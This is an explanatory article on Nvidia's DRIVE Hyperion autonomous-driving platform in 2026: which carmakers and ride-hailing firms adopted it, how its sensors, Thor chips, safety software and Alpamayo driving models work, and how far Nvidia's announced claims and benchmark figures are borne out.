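# The carmakers and ride-hailing firms that adopted Nvidia's DRIVE Hyperion in March 2026

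## What Nvidia and its partners announced in March 2026

In a press release on 16 March 2026, during its GTC developer conference in San Jose, California, the American chip company Nvidia announced that four carmakers were building vehicles on DRIVE Hyperion, its design for the computers and sensors of a self-driving car (Nvidia, 2026, *BYD, Geely, Isuzu and Nissan Adopt NVIDIA DRIVE Hyperion for Level 4 Vehicles*). The carmakers were BYD and Geely of China and Isuzu and Nissan of Japan. Nvidia also named four other firms using the design to develop driverless services: the ride-hailing companies Bolt (Estonia), Grab (Singapore) and Lyft (United States), and TIER IV, a Japanese developer of driving software. In a second release the same day, Nvidia announced that it was expanding its partnership with the South Korean carmakers Hyundai and Kia.

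DRIVE Hyperion is Nvidia's reference architecture, a tested design of computers, sensors and connections that other firms can copy or adapt. A firm that adopts it may use Nvidia's driving software, write its own, or buy it from another supplier. This software detects what is on the road and controls steering, acceleration and braking. "Adoption" can mean anything from ordering a fleet to intending to work from Nvidia's design. In March Nvidia described work in development and did not report that any of these firms was carrying passengers without a driver on Hyperion.

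### The driving levels and "level 4-ready"

How far a car drives itself depends on who has to watch the road. The industry uses a scale from 0 to 5, which the engineering society SAE International maintains, and the 2026 announcements concern the middle of it:

- **Level 2:** the car steers and controls its speed while a person supervises at all times. "Level 2+" is an industry label for more capable versions.
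- **Level 3:** the car drives itself in set conditions, but a person must take over when asked.
- **Level 4:** the car does all the driving within set conditions and needs no human to take over.

Level 2 and Level 4 differ more in who is responsible than in how well the system drives. A good Level 2+ system may cross a city without anyone touching the wheel, but it is still Level 2 because the person in the driver's seat has to catch its mistakes. The "set conditions", which engineers call operating conditions, are the roads, speeds, weather and areas in which the system may drive. A bus that drives itself along only one fixed route can be Level 4. So can a robotaxi, a car that carries paying passengers with no human driver, even if it never leaves a few districts of one city.

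"Level 4-ready" is Nvidia's term, not an SAE grade, for a vehicle whose computers and sensors are meant to be sufficient for Level 4. The phrase was already in use when Hyperion 10, the current version, came out in October 2025 (The Robot Report, *NVIDIA partners with Uber to deploy AVs starting in 2027*, 2025). In January 2026, Nvidia described Hyperion as a computer and sensor design intended to make any vehicle Level 4-ready (*NVIDIA Expands Global DRIVE Hyperion Ecosystem*).

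Hyperion 10 has two main chips and redundant sensors because a Level 4 car has to keep driving safely when a part fails, with nobody at hand to take over. Besides this hardware, the car needs software that can drive unsupervised, tests rigorous enough to show that it can, and a regulator's permission to carry people that way.

A car described as level 4-ready can still need a driver, as the Mercedes-Benz S-Class shows. In January, Nvidia said the new model had an "L4-ready architecture" in *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV*. Eight months later, Nvidia still listed the S-Class robotaxi as in development with Mercedes-Benz and Uber.

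### The main release, summary against body

Nvidia's main release opens with a five-point summary that does not match the detailed text below it for several firms. The table compares the two and adds the wording from *Physical AI Takes the Wheel*, Nvidia's September 2026 survey of robotaxi companies that use its technology.

| Company | Summary, March | Body, March | Survey, September |
|---|---|---|---|
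| BYD | Building level 4-ready vehicles on Hyperion | Developing a Level 4 programme on Hyperion | Not listed |
| Geely | Building level 4-ready vehicles on Hyperion | Developing a Level 4 programme on Hyperion | Plans to develop and commercialise robotaxis on Hyperion with partners |
| Nissan | Building level 4-ready vehicles on Hyperion | Developing a Level 4 programme on Hyperion, with Wayve's software | Developing a robotaxi programme with Wayve and Uber, using a prototype |
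| Isuzu | Building level 4-ready vehicles on Hyperion | Developing a Level 4 bus with TIER IV, using the Thor chip | "Deploying" Level 4 buses with TIER IV, on Hyperion and Thor |
| TIER IV | Scaling robotaxi development on Hyperion | Developing the bus with Isuzu | "Deploying" the buses with Isuzu |
| Bolt | Scaling robotaxi development on Hyperion | "Leveraging" Hyperion | Uses Nvidia technologies to develop autonomous vehicles in Europe |
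| Grab | Scaling robotaxi development on Hyperion | "Leveraging" Hyperion | Partner of WeRide, which plans to bring a Hyperion-based vehicle to South-East Asia |
| Lyft | Scaling robotaxi development on Hyperion | "Leveraging" Hyperion | Plans to use Hyperion as the reference for future fleets |

The announcement's summary and body differ most on Isuzu. Nvidia names Isuzu in the headline and lists it in the summary as one of four carmakers building on Hyperion, but in the body it lists only BYD, Geely and Nissan as carmakers with Hyperion programmes. The body mentions Isuzu separately, for a driverless bus it is developing with TIER IV using DRIVE AGX Thor, the in-car chip at the centre of Hyperion. Nvidia adds that Thor is part of Hyperion, which is true, but it also sells the chip without the rest of the design, so the bus may not have Hyperion's sensors or layout. Nvidia also says in the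 summary that TIER IV is scaling robotaxis alongside three ride-hailing companies, but the only TIER IV project in the body is the bus.

Reports differed on Isuzu's role. IAA Mobility's *Nvidia Massively Expands Global Partner Network for Level 4 Autonomous Driving* (2026), from the organisers of the German motor show, followed the body of the announcement and described Isuzu and TIER IV as developing buses on Thor, as did the technology site The Decoder. The trade site EVMagz listed Isuzu with BYD, Geely and Nissan as carmakers planning to deploy the platform in future vehicles.

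The body of Nvidia's announcement supports the summary on BYD, Geely and Nissan, but "building level 4-ready vehicles" becomes "developing next-generation level 4 AV programs", and a programme can end without producing a vehicle. Nvidia said Nissan would use driving software from Wayve, a British company, but did not say whose software BYD and Geely would use. BYD is absent from the September survey, but this is weak evidence of anything because the survey was about robotaxis and Nvidia had never said in March that BYD's vehicles would be taxis.

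The release uses its vaguest verb, "leveraging", for Bolt, Grab and Lyft, and it is not obvious what a ride-hailing company would do with a design for a car's electronics. The later wording is slightly clearer. Lyft intends to use Hyperion as the reference for vehicles in its future fleets. Grab is linked to Hyperion through WeRide, a Chinese robotaxi developer that puts the hardware in its own vehicle, the GXR. According to IAA Mobility, Nvidia provides Hyperion technology to Bolt in exchange for data from Bolt's fleet. None of these arrangements is an order for cars. Nvidia also defines its users broadly, and its September survey includes Tesla because Tesla trains its driving networks on Nvidia supercomputers.

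### The Hyundai and Kia release

Two days after the announcements, TechInsights wrote in *NVIDIA DRIVE Hyperion Gathers Momentum* (2026) that the picture was more nuanced than the partner list suggested, and that the two releases carried "meaningfully different commercial implications". One difference is that the first release is about Level 4 programmes, while the second, *Hyundai Motor, Kia and NVIDIA Expand Strategic Partnership* (Nvidia, 2026), is in large part about driver assistance in cars that people will buy and drive.

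For Hyundai, too, the summary goes further than the body. According to the summary, the partnership "includes" deployment of Level 2+ systems in select vehicles and "level 4 robotaxi innovation through Motional", Hyundai's autonomous-driving joint venture. In the body, Hyundai Motor Group "plans to integrate" Nvidia technology supporting "level 2 and above" in select vehicles. "Level 2 and above" is looser than "Level 2+", since plain Level 2 would satisfy it. Nvidia did not name a model.

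The wording on Motional in the body of the announcement is even more cautious. Nvidia "will explore" expanded collaboration with the company on Level 4 robotaxis, which is only an agreement to talk. The executives Nvidia quoted were less careful. Rishi Dhall, its vice president of automotive, spoke of "scalable robotaxi services with Motional" as part of what the two groups were building. Six months later, in September, Nvidia still wrote that it "will also explore" the collaboration.

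By 2 December 2026, Motional was carrying Uber customers in Las Vegas in fully driverless vehicles, according to *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas* (Broderick, 2026). That service should not be counted as a result of the March release, because Nvidia did not tie any launch to its new talks with Motional. The word "expanded" implies that the two companies already worked together in some way, but Nvidia did not describe how.

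In the more concrete part of the Hyundai deal, Hyundai supplies driving data from its large fleet and Nvidia supplies the computers to train models on it. The partners want to collect data on the road, train and refine the models, test them in simulation, put them in production cars, and then repeat the cycle. They intend the same software to cover Level 2 through Level 4. Nvidia did not say when any stage of the cycle would be running.

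### The disclaimer and the missing figures

Nvidia ends both releases with the same legal text. The company warns that its statements about products and features "should not be interpreted as a commitment, promise, or legal obligation", that it will offer many of those products and features on a "when-and-if-available basis", and that it accepts no liability for delay or failure to deliver them. It also classes its expectations about partners as forward-looking statements, which under American securities law are forecasts, not guarantees.

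Listed American companies routinely attach such language to announcements, and Nvidia used the same paragraphs in June, so they are no sign that it privately doubted its partners. They do make clear, though, that the release is not a contract with any of the firms on the March list and that nobody could hold Nvidia to that list.

Nvidia gave no vehicle numbers, prices or launch dates for BYD, Geely, Isuzu, Nissan, Bolt, Grab, Lyft, TIER IV, Hyundai or Kia. The main release quotes only Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. But Hyundai supplied a statement from Heung-Soo Kim, an executive vice president, who called the deal a milestone.

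### The Uber agreement

Unlike the other partners, Uber gave cities and dates. Uber and Nvidia's *NVIDIA to Launch L4 Software-Driven Robotaxis on Uber Across 28 Cities* describes plans for a fleet that runs entirely on Nvidia's driving software, starting in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in the first half of 2027 and reaching 28 cities in North America, Europe, Australia and Asia by 2028. In each city, cars will first collect data on local streets to train Alpamayo, Nvidia's family of open driving models. The service will then launch with human operators and later become driverless. The partners could meet the 2027 date with a person still in the driver's seat, since driverless operation in all 28 cities is planned for 2028.

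The target year was still 2027 at the last check. Dara Khosrowshahi, Uber's chief executive, said in Uber's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) on 5 August that he expected to be in Los Angeles and San Francisco with Nvidia "in 2027", and in 28 cities by 2028. He did not mention the first half of 2027. He may have been loosening the plan or just describing it more briefly, and one spoken sentence is not enough to tell which. Nvidia repeated the goal of 28 cities in September.

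The Decoder questioned in March whether the timeline would hold, and another Uber project gives some reason to doubt it. On the August call, Khosrowshahi listed a Bay Area service using Lucid cars and software from the developer Nuro among the launches due in the rest of 2026. Fully driverless testing of those cars began only in November (Moon, 2026, *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis*), and *Uber Launches Driverless Robotaxi Testing in Bay Area* (Focal News, 2026) put the public launch in early 2027. The Lucid cars use Nvidia's Thor chip, but Nuro's software drives them, so they do not count towards the 28-city plan.

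Expectations about fleet size have changed much more. When Hyperion 10 appeared in October 2025, Axios' *Nvidia's automotive play* reported that Uber planned to add 100,000 vehicles with the system to its network by 2027, though The Robot Report said deployment would only start that year. ABC Bourse's *Uber dépasse les attentes de Wall Street* (2026) reported that in November 2026 Khosrowshahi expected about 700 fully autonomous vehicles on Uber's platform by the end of the year and more than 2,000 by 2027. These later figures cover all of Uber's partners, and the fleet using Nvidia's software is one of many.

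### How the list of adopters grew

The March announcements were one of five rounds in a year. The dates below are when Nvidia or its partners made the news public. Several firms appear in more than one round, so adding up the rounds would overcount them.

- **28 October 2025.** Nvidia launched Hyperion 10 at its conference in Washington, D.C. The carmakers Stellantis, Lucid and Mercedes-Benz signed on, as Axios reported, with Uber as an early partner.
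- **January 2026.** At the CES trade show in Las Vegas Nvidia added suppliers. Astemo, AUMOVIO, Bosch, Magna, Quanta and ZF were building control units on the design; AUMOVIO, Aeva, Arbe, Hesai, Omnivision and Sony had qualified sensors for it.
- **16 March 2026.** BYD, Geely, Isuzu, Nissan, Bolt, Grab, Lyft and TIER IV joined the list, and Hyundai, Kia and Uber extended their agreements.
- **1 June 2026.** Nvidia (2026), in *NVIDIA DRIVE Hyperion Becomes the Global Platform for a Robotaxi-Ready World*, named Foxconn, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, which plans a robotaxi service in Taiwan in 2028, beginning with routes between airport and city. The Vietnamese carmaker VinFast was working with the software firm Autobrains on Level 4 vehicles for South-East Asia. HUMAIN, a Saudi AI company, wanted to bring Hyperion robotaxis to its home market. Uber and Autobrains said that they would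 start a programme in Munich before the end of the year, with a carmaker still to be named.
- **October 2026.** Volvo Cars extended its partnership with Nvidia in the middle of the month, as Vimal (2026), in *Volvo Cars extends Nvidia automated driving partnership*, reported. At GTC Berlin on 21 October Nvidia presented Volvo's plans together with those of Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen Commercial Vehicles, the freight company Einride and Bolt, which now aimed for at least 25,000 Lucid vehicles in Europe. 凤凰网's *英伟达GTC柏林扩大欧洲自动驾驶合作* (2026), a Chinese report from the day, adds that TIER IV and the Technical University of Munich planned to use Hyperion for driverless public transport in Germany. None of the European projects was yet running as a full commercial service on public roads, and most still needed regulators' approval, according to Potter, in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European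 Self-Driving Push*.

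## How the DRIVE Hyperion platform works

In a car built to Nvidia's design, sensors around the body send measurements to two central chips. These chips run an operating system and a layer of safety software. The driving software runs on top of both and plans the car's path a few seconds ahead. Nvidia offers products for nearly every stage of this process.

### The sensors

Hyperion 10 has 38 sensors of four types. The counts below come from Nvidia's September survey.

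| Sensor | Number | What it contributes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 14 | Colour and fine detail, such as traffic lights, signs and lane markings | Glare, darkness and dirt; no direct measurement of distance |
| Radar | 9 | Distance and speed, from reflected radio waves, even in rain, fog or darkness | Coarse outlines |
| Lidar | 3 | Precise three-dimensional shapes, from reflected laser light, by day or night | Fog and heavy spray scatter the light |
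| Ultrasonic | 12 | Objects within a few metres, from reflected sound | Range too short for anything but slow manoeuvres |

Engineers combine different types of sensor because each type fails in different conditions. Glare from a low sun may wash out a pedestrian in a camera image, while the person's outline is still clear in the lidar data. Radar directly measures how fast a lorry in front is slowing, whereas camera software has to infer it from changes between frames. Sensor fusion combines the measurements into one model of the surroundings.

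The number of lidars seems to have changed. In November 2025, a few days after the launch, Counterpoint Research's *NVIDIA Advances Frontier of Level 4 Autonomous Driving With DRIVE AGX Hyperion* (2025) listed one lidar and the same number of each other sensor as now. Nvidia probably revised the design, though an error in one of the lists would also explain the difference. Each extra lidar costs money and needs a place in the bodywork. According to Counterpoint Research, carmakers can adopt the sensor set as it is or adapt it, and Nvidia provides guidance on where to put each sensor.

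### The Thor chips

Both chips are DRIVE AGX Thors. Nvidia's *LLM Info* (2026), a reference page on the Alpamayo models, lists Thor at up to 2,000 teraflops in FP4, with 64 gigabytes of memory. That is 2,000 trillion calculations a second on four-bit numbers, which can take at most 16 values. Such coarse numbers let a chip do more calculations at once, but developers then have to check that a model still drives as well after its numbers are rounded this heavily.

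Counterpoint Research puts Thor's speed at more than 2,000 TOPS per chip but doesn't state the precision. Chips of this kind typically perform about half as many operations per second on eight-bit numbers as on four-bit numbers, so a rival chip rated at 1,000 TOPS in eight bits may be about as fast. Comparing Thor with BYD's own driving chip, for example, requires knowing the precision of both figures.

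If a car with two Thors is to keep going on one chip, the software it needs for that has to fit on one chip, so the second Thor does not simply double the computing power available for driving. The Nvidia survey describes the two chips as redundant but does not break down how they share the work. Tensor, which is developing a Level 4 car for private buyers, instead puts eight Thors in each vehicle.

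### Driving on after a failure

Nvidia designed Hyperion 10 to support fail-operational sensing and computing, meaning the system is meant to keep working, perhaps at reduced capacity, after a sensor or computer fails.

If a front camera fails on a city street, neighbouring cameras still cover part of its view, and radar and lidar still detect what is ahead. The software can slow the car to suit the remaining sensor coverage or, if there is too little, find somewhere safe to stop. If one Thor computer fails, the other has to take over quickly enough to keep the car on its path, then either finish the trip or pull over.

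Nvidia's duplicate components cover only its own part of the car, so the carmaker has to provide backup power, steering and braking. Two computers on one power supply will both stop when it fails, and a working computer is of little use if the only brake actuator has jammed. Duplication works best against faults that affect one part at a time. The same software bug can disable both chips, and a snowstorm can obscure most of the cameras at once, which is another reason to use several types of sensor.

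### DriveOS and Halos OS

DriveOS, the operating system, divides up processor time and memory so that a fault in the entertainment system, for example, cannot delay a braking command. Nvidia builds its safety software, Halos OS, on top of DriveOS in three layers. The lowest is Halos Core. Above it is safety middleware, which passes data between programs and monitors for faults. The top layer consists of safety applications, which a carmaker can install alongside the driving software.

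Nvidia advertises DriveOS as "ASIL D-certified". ASIL stands for Automotive Safety Integrity Level, a scale in the international standard ISO 26262. For each way a car's electronics could malfunction, engineers estimate how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would matter, and how easily a driver could keep control. These estimates give a level from A to D, and D carries the strictest requirements. Sudden loss of steering at speed is typically rated D. The testing organisation TÜV SÜD certified DriveOS, which means its assessors accepted the way Nvidia designed and tested it against malfunctions such as software crashes, corrupted memory and tasks that finish too late.

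A driving model can make a bad decision even when the computer running it works perfectly. For example, it might mistake the pale side of a lorry for open sky. This is not a malfunction under ISO 26262, so the DriveOS certificate does not cover it. Other standards cover such errors, including ISO 21448, on hazards from systems that work as designed, and ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles. The certificate also applies only to the operating system, so a carmaker that installs DriveOS can use it as evidence but still has to show that the finished car is safe.

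### A rule-based check on a learned model

The safety applications in Halos OS include what Nvidia calls an NCAP five-star active safety stack. NCAPs are new-car assessment programmes, which crash-test cars and publish star ratings for buyers. "Active safety" covers functions such as automatic emergency braking. Nvidia presents this software as guardrails for AI that plans by reasoning.

In the usual arrangement, the learned model proposes a path and a simpler program checks it before the car follows it. The checker applies rules written by engineers, for instance that the car must always be able to stop before an obstacle in its lane. If the proposed path breaks a rule, the checker brakes or substitutes a safer path. The main attraction of this arrangement is that engineers can test a short list of rules far more thoroughly than a network with billions of adjustable numbers. They have to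 show that the checker catches the errors that would hurt people, but not that the model never errs.

The protection this gives depends on what the checker can detect and what its rules cover. A rule about obstacles does not prevent a car from driving past a police officer who is stopping traffic. Braking can also be dangerous, since a false alarm on a motorway can cause a rear-end collision. A five-star NCAP rating does not measure driverless performance, because NCAP ratings apply to cars with a person at the wheel. Occasionally rescuing an inattentive driver is easier than supervising every decision for years.

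### Whose software does the driving

In its June release, Nvidia counted its own driving software, DRIVE AV, as part of Hyperion, along with the computers, sensors and Halos OS, but in September it described Hyperion as an architecture of computers and sensors. The narrower description fits the adopters better because many of them use other software.

Nvidia also renamed or replaced its own driving software during 2026. In March the Uber plan relied on DRIVE AV, and in September Nvidia still listed DRIVE AV for the Mercedes-Benz S-Class, with the Alpamayo models as a separate item. In October, Bolt and Volvo's plans used "Alpamayo Stack", which Potter describes as the driving software that carmakers can pair with Hyperion instead of their own code. DRIVE AV had filled the same role, but neither Potter nor 凤凰网 mentions it in connection with the October plans. Alpamayo Stack is most likely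 the new name for DRIVE AV, with the Alpamayo models built in.

The new name, Alpamayo Stack, is easy to confuse with the Alpamayo models. As recently as August, Nvidia listed the belief that Alpamayo was its self-driving stack as a common error about the family. Alpamayo Stack is also intended for cars that are not driverless. iMagazine's *Volvo i NVIDIA szykują autonomiczną jazdę od drzwi do drzwi* (2026) describes Volvo's planned system as "level 2++", which would still require a person to supervise.

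The second option is to use a third party's software. When Hyperion 10 appeared, Counterpoint Research named Avride, May Mobility, Momenta, Nuro, Pony.ai, Wayve and WeRide as developers whose software the platform could host. Nissan and VinFast have chosen this option, and TIER IV builds on Autoware, an open-source driving system. Adopters can also write their own software. The freight company Einride is doing so for its driverless trucks, but it uses Alpamayo and other Nvidia models for training and validation.

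### From video to a path

The Alpamayo models are vision-language-action models, neural networks that take in images and text and produce both words and a planned movement. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) is the technical paper on the first of them, since renamed Alpamayo 1. The model works through four steps:

1. An image encoder cuts each camera picture into small patches and turns them into tokens, the units that a language model processes. A picture of 448 by 280 pixels becomes 160 tokens, so seven cameras yield 1,120 for each moment. An optional encoder that merges the views first needs only 288.
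2. The model adds tokens for the car's recent motion and, where available, for text such as "turn left at the next junction".
3. A language model called Cosmos-Reason reads the whole sequence and writes a short explanation of what the car should do and why.
4. A smaller network, the action expert, turns this material into a path. It starts from random numbers and refines them in ten steps into a usable plan.

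The plan consists of 64 pairs of numbers, one pair for each tenth of a second over the next 6.4 seconds. Each pair gives an acceleration *a* and a curvature *κ*, which is how sharply the path bends. Simple equations of motion convert them into speed *v* and heading *θ*, where Δt is 0.1 seconds:

*v*(next) = *v* + *a*Δt

*θ*(next) = *θ* + *κ*(*v*Δt + ½*a*Δt²)

The bracket in the second line is the distance the car covers in that tenth of a second. For example, a car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres a second) brakes at 2 metres per second squared on a bend with a radius of 50 metres. After 0.1 seconds it has slowed to 13.7 metres a second, moved about 1.4 metres and turned about 1.6 degrees. Nvidia's researchers first had the model predict positions directly, but noise in the recorded positions disturbed the training. Planning in acceleration and curvature also rules out paths no car could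 follow, such as a sudden sideways jump.

The published Alpamayo models take in camera video but no radar or lidar data, and the experiments in *Alpamayo-R1* used only two forward-facing cameras. Unless the developer extends the model, a Hyperion car running it would have to send data from its other sensors to different software, such as the rule-based check.

### How the model learns to explain itself

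Nvidia calls the explanations Chain-of-Causation traces. In one example from *Alpamayo-R1*, the car approaches an all-way stop, and the model outputs the explanation that the car is stopping for the sign and must yield to a black SUV and a white pickup truck already in the junction.

Training takes three stages. The model first learns to output paths from recorded human driving. It then learns to write explanations from 700,000 labelled video segments. Earlier collections of such labels were full of vague advice to be careful, and some explained decisions by citing events that happened later. Nvidia's labellers had to choose each decision, such as yielding or changing lanes, from a fixed list, and could cite only causes visible in the two seconds before it. AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, wrote most of the labels, but the researchers consider it essential to have human-checked labels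 for about a tenth of the data.

The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and receives a score with three parts. A larger AI model marks the explanation from 0 to 5 against a reference. A set of rules awards 1 if the explanation agrees with the planned path and 0 if it does not, so a model that writes "slow down" while planning to accelerate scores 0 on this part. The

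third part penalises collisions, jerky motion and distance from what the human driver did. This stage raised the explanation scores by 45% and the agreement between explanation and path by 37%.

Nvidia promotes the traces as a way to audit decisions, and they should help engineers tell whether a mistake began in perception or planning. They are weaker evidence of why the car acted as it did. The action expert uses the model's internal record of the explanation, so the words can influence the path. But a car that brakes for the vehicle ahead while the text mentions a pedestrian would still pass the agreement test, because both reasons imply slowing down. The explanation score should catch some of these cases during training, though comparing texts cannot show what produced the path. *DriveMA* (2026), a study of such driving models, also found a persistent gap between decisions and paths, in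 which a model can state the right decision and then plan a path that does not carry it out.

### The 43% result

In the September survey, Nvidia reported that adding reasoning data cut a model's path error on a "challenging" driving test by 43%, from 2.08 to 1.18. The added data consisted of written reasoning and meta-actions, which are short commands with times attached. In *Counterfactual VLA* (2025), for example, a model might plan to keep its speed for 0.9 seconds and then accelerate.

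Nvidia did not name the test, the model or the unit. The unit is almost certainly metres, since the measure, minimum average displacement error, is a distance. Researchers usually have the model generate several paths, six in Nvidia's papers, measure how far each lies on average from the path the human driver took, and count only the closest. Nvidia's survey describes the figure as the predicted path's average deviation, without mentioning that only the closest path counts. A real car can follow only one path, and no comparison afterwards shows which of six was best.

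Better-documented comparisons show much smaller gains. In *Alpamayo-R1*, Nvidia trained otherwise identical models with and without the written explanations and measured the error over six seconds:

| Test | Paths only | With explanations | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cases, 0.5 billion parameters, route given | 0.994 m | 0.868 m | 13% |
| Ordinary cases, 0.5 billion parameters, route given | 0.834 m | 0.794 m | 5% |
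| Ordinary cases, 3 billion parameters, no route | 0.976 m | 0.908 m | 7% |
| Unnamed test in the September survey | 2.08 | 1.18 | 43% |

Explanations help most in hard cases, but even there, the improvement over the first three seconds is only from 31.5 to 29 centimetres. Those seconds matter most for a car that replans continually. The 43% figure may well be accurate for a weaker starting model or a harder test, but it is not a gain to expect from adding reasoning data in general, and it does not mean 43% fewer accidents.

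Alpamayo 2 Super has 34 billion parameters, up from 10 billion in Alpamayo 1.5, but its path error is almost the same. On 1,434 hard samples, Nvidia measured an error of 1.22 metres for Alpamayo 1, 0.916 metres for Alpamayo 1.5 and 0.911 metres for Alpamayo 2 Super. On Nvidia's test of reasoning in unfamiliar situations, Alpamayo 2 Super scored 0.433, below the 0.502 scored by GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model.

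### Alpamayo 2 Edge and the time budget

Most of the Alpamayo models are too large to run in a car. Nvidia offers them for distillation, in which a developer runs the large model in a data centre and trains a smaller one to imitate its outputs. In October 2026 Nvidia presented Alpamayo 2 Edge, which is small enough to run in the car. It has 2 billion parameters, and according to 凤凰网 Nvidia designed it to run ten times a second on Thor.

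At 50 km/h a car covers 13.9 metres a second, so it moves about 1.4 metres between decisions. At 120 km/h it moves 3.3 metres. Between decisions, the control system keeps following the most recent path.

Nvidia's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (November 2026) gives the time from camera image to finished path on Thor as 160 to 190 milliseconds. At 50 km/h, the car travels 2.2 to 2.6 metres before the brakes begin to act. The chip can still make ten decisions a second if it starts on new images before it has finished with the old ones. Otherwise it would make about five or six, and ten would remain a design goal. The earlier Alpamayo 1 took 99 milliseconds, but it ran on an RTX Pro 6000, a workstation graphics card, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Training Cars to Reason*.

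Writing text takes time, so Alpamayo 2 Edge generates an explanation only when the situation calls for one. This is sensible, and it fits the finding in *DriveMA* that small models struggle to write long explanations without inventing things, and to use them afterwards. But it leaves no written explanations of routine driving to audit. If the model wrongly treats a situation as routine, investigators will have no explanation from that moment.

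Nvidia uses AlpaJudge, a separate model that its developers calibrated against human ratings, to check what the small model writes. AlpaJudge scores explanations, selects useful training examples and supplies rewards during training. In August, Nvidia expected the first production cars with distilled Alpamayo models around the end of 2026 or early 2027. It also warned that the Alpamayo family's more than 600,000 downloads should not be taken as a sign of use in production.

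### Training and testing in simulation

Nvidia offers tools for making and replaying rare situations that a test fleet might not meet in years of driving, such as a child on a sledge at a motorway exit. Omniverse NuRec turns recordings of real drives into three-dimensional scenes that a computer can show from new angles, including those of a vehicle with a different sensor layout. Cosmos, a family of generative models, then varies the weather, lighting and traffic. AlpaSim puts a driving model in control of a simulated vehicle in the scene.

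With recorded data alone, developers can only compare a model's path with the recorded drive, which engineers call open-loop testing. If the model changes lanes, the car alongside carries on as it did in the recording, even where a real driver would have braked. In a closed loop, the simulator carries out each action and updates the scene before the model makes its next decision, so small errors can build up into large ones, as they do on the road. Nvidia's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* introduced AlpaGym, which uses the same loop for training and adds simulated traffic that reacts to the car. This training improved Alpamayo 2 Edge's closed-loop performance by 48.9% over the best version without it.

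In simulation, the reasoning model in *Alpamayo-R1* left the road 35% less often than a model that only planned paths, and had 25% fewer close encounters with other road users. These percentages are weaker evidence than they appear, because the test had only 75 scenes of 20 seconds each, and a handful of incidents can shift them a great deal. The other vehicles also followed their recorded paths whatever the car did. The researchers excluded incidents in which the car had strayed more than four metres from the recorded route, because the rebuilt images become unreliable there, so the results may leave out some of the worst driving.

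On a later set of 913 scenes, Alpamayo 2 Super had an AlpaSim score of 1.50 ± 0.13, compared with 1.37 ± 0.10 for Alpamayo 1.5, so the ranges overlap. *Alpamayo-R1* defines the score as the average number of kilometres between incidents. If Nvidia has kept that definition, Alpamayo 2 Super had an incident about every 1.5 kilometres. The models were tested in simulation without the safety layer of a finished car, but these results are still far from what a robotaxi needs.

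### Halos SAFE

Nvidia introduced Halos SAFE, a framework for collecting safety evidence, in Berlin in October 2026. It applies the same scenarios and performance targets to simulation, software tests, tests of the in-car computer, road trials and the monitoring of cars in service. A developer might simulate a pedestrian stepping out between parked vans thousands of times, repeat the scenario on a Thor computer on a test bench and on a closed track, and then look for similar moments in fleet data. According to Potter, this should give regulators evidence they can trace back to particular tests, which would be more informative than a plain pass or fail.

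The framework covers systems from Level 2 functions to Level 4 robotaxis. Nvidia developed the evaluation procedures with the engineering firms dSPACE and IVEX and the testing organisation TÜV Rheinland. The wider group includes Volvo Cars, Mercedes-Benz and Jaguar Land Rover.

Traceable evidence would be valuable because regulators otherwise receive a different set of tests from every company. But regulators still have to decide how safe is safe enough, and good records do not help with a danger that nobody included in the scenarios. It is also awkward for one company to sell the chip, the driving software, the simulator and the method for judging all three. TÜV Rheinland's involvement reduces this concern somewhat, though helping to design an evaluation is different from certifying a car.

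### What a shared platform saves

The main argument for Hyperion is that it reduces repeated work. Counterpoint Research explains that carmakers used to combine computers, operating systems and sensors from separate suppliers, and had to integrate and test them again for each project. With a tested combination, much of that work is done only once. Larger orders for the same parts should also lower prices, and suppliers can develop products for many customers at once.

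凤凰网 reports, citing Nvidia, that a Porsche-led system for processing fleet data and evaluating models should cut repeat road tests by up to 90% and development time by up to 85%. Both figures are forecasts of the maximum savings. They relate to Nvidia's tools in Microsoft's cloud, which a carmaker could use without Hyperion in its cars.

The savings are largest for hardware and smallest for driving behaviour. A radar that Nvidia has tested does not need testing from scratch, but its view changes when a carmaker moves it from a saloon's bumper to the front of a bus. Alpamayo 1.5 and later models accept varying numbers of cameras, which makes such changes easier, though they still take work. Evidence about driving behaviour hardly transfers between adopters with different software. If Wayve's program handles a roundabout well on Hyperion, that is no reason to trust Autoware on the same roundabout.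 The faster fleet learning that Nvidia promised in March has the same limit, because companies would have to share data as well as use the same computers.

The other drawback is dependence on one supplier. A fault in DriveOS or Thor could affect many brands at once, whereas separate designs would confine it to one. Nvidia also restricts some of its "open" material. Developers can use the Alpamayo models commercially, but they may use Nvidia's 1,700-hour driving dataset only for work with Nvidia technology, and the dataset licence expires 12 months after download.

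### What the adopter still has to supply

A company that chooses the complete package, including Nvidia's driving software, still has to do most of the work of running a driverless service.

| Task | What Nvidia offers | What remains for the adopter and its partners |
|---|---|---|
| Integration | Chips, operating system, tested sensors and advice on placement | Fitting and calibrating them in a particular vehicle, with backup power, steering and brakes |
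| Driving software | Alpamayo Stack, or models and tools for building another program | Choosing it, adapting it to local roads and keeping it up to date |
| Safety case | Certificates for components, simulation and the Halos SAFE framework | A reasoned argument, with evidence, that this vehicle is safe enough in its own operating conditions |
| Permits | Test records that an applicant can submit | Applications to each authority, and compliance with its conditions |
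| Remote support | Nothing comparable in the platform | Staff who can advise a car that is stuck, talk to passengers and deal with the police |
| Fleet operation | Tools for monitoring and for learning from fleet data | Buying, charging, cleaning, repairing and insuring the cars |

The safety case is probably the hardest of these to buy from another company. In the model card for *Alpamayo 1.5 10B*, Nvidia tells developers that they need to do additional testing with data from their intended use before deployment. Even if the car is the same, developers need different evidence for a city with trams and narrow streets than for a suburb with wide, straight roads.

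Several firms can divide the work. For the fleet that Uber and Nvidia announced in October 2025, Counterpoint Research expected carmakers to build the vehicles, Nvidia to provide the computers and sensor design, and Uber to buy the cars and run the service. Foxconn plans to handle design, manufacturing and sensor integration itself for its Taiwanese service. Waymo and Baidu have done much more of this work themselves, which takes more money but leaves fewer companies to coordinate when something goes wrong.

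## BYD and its own driving chip

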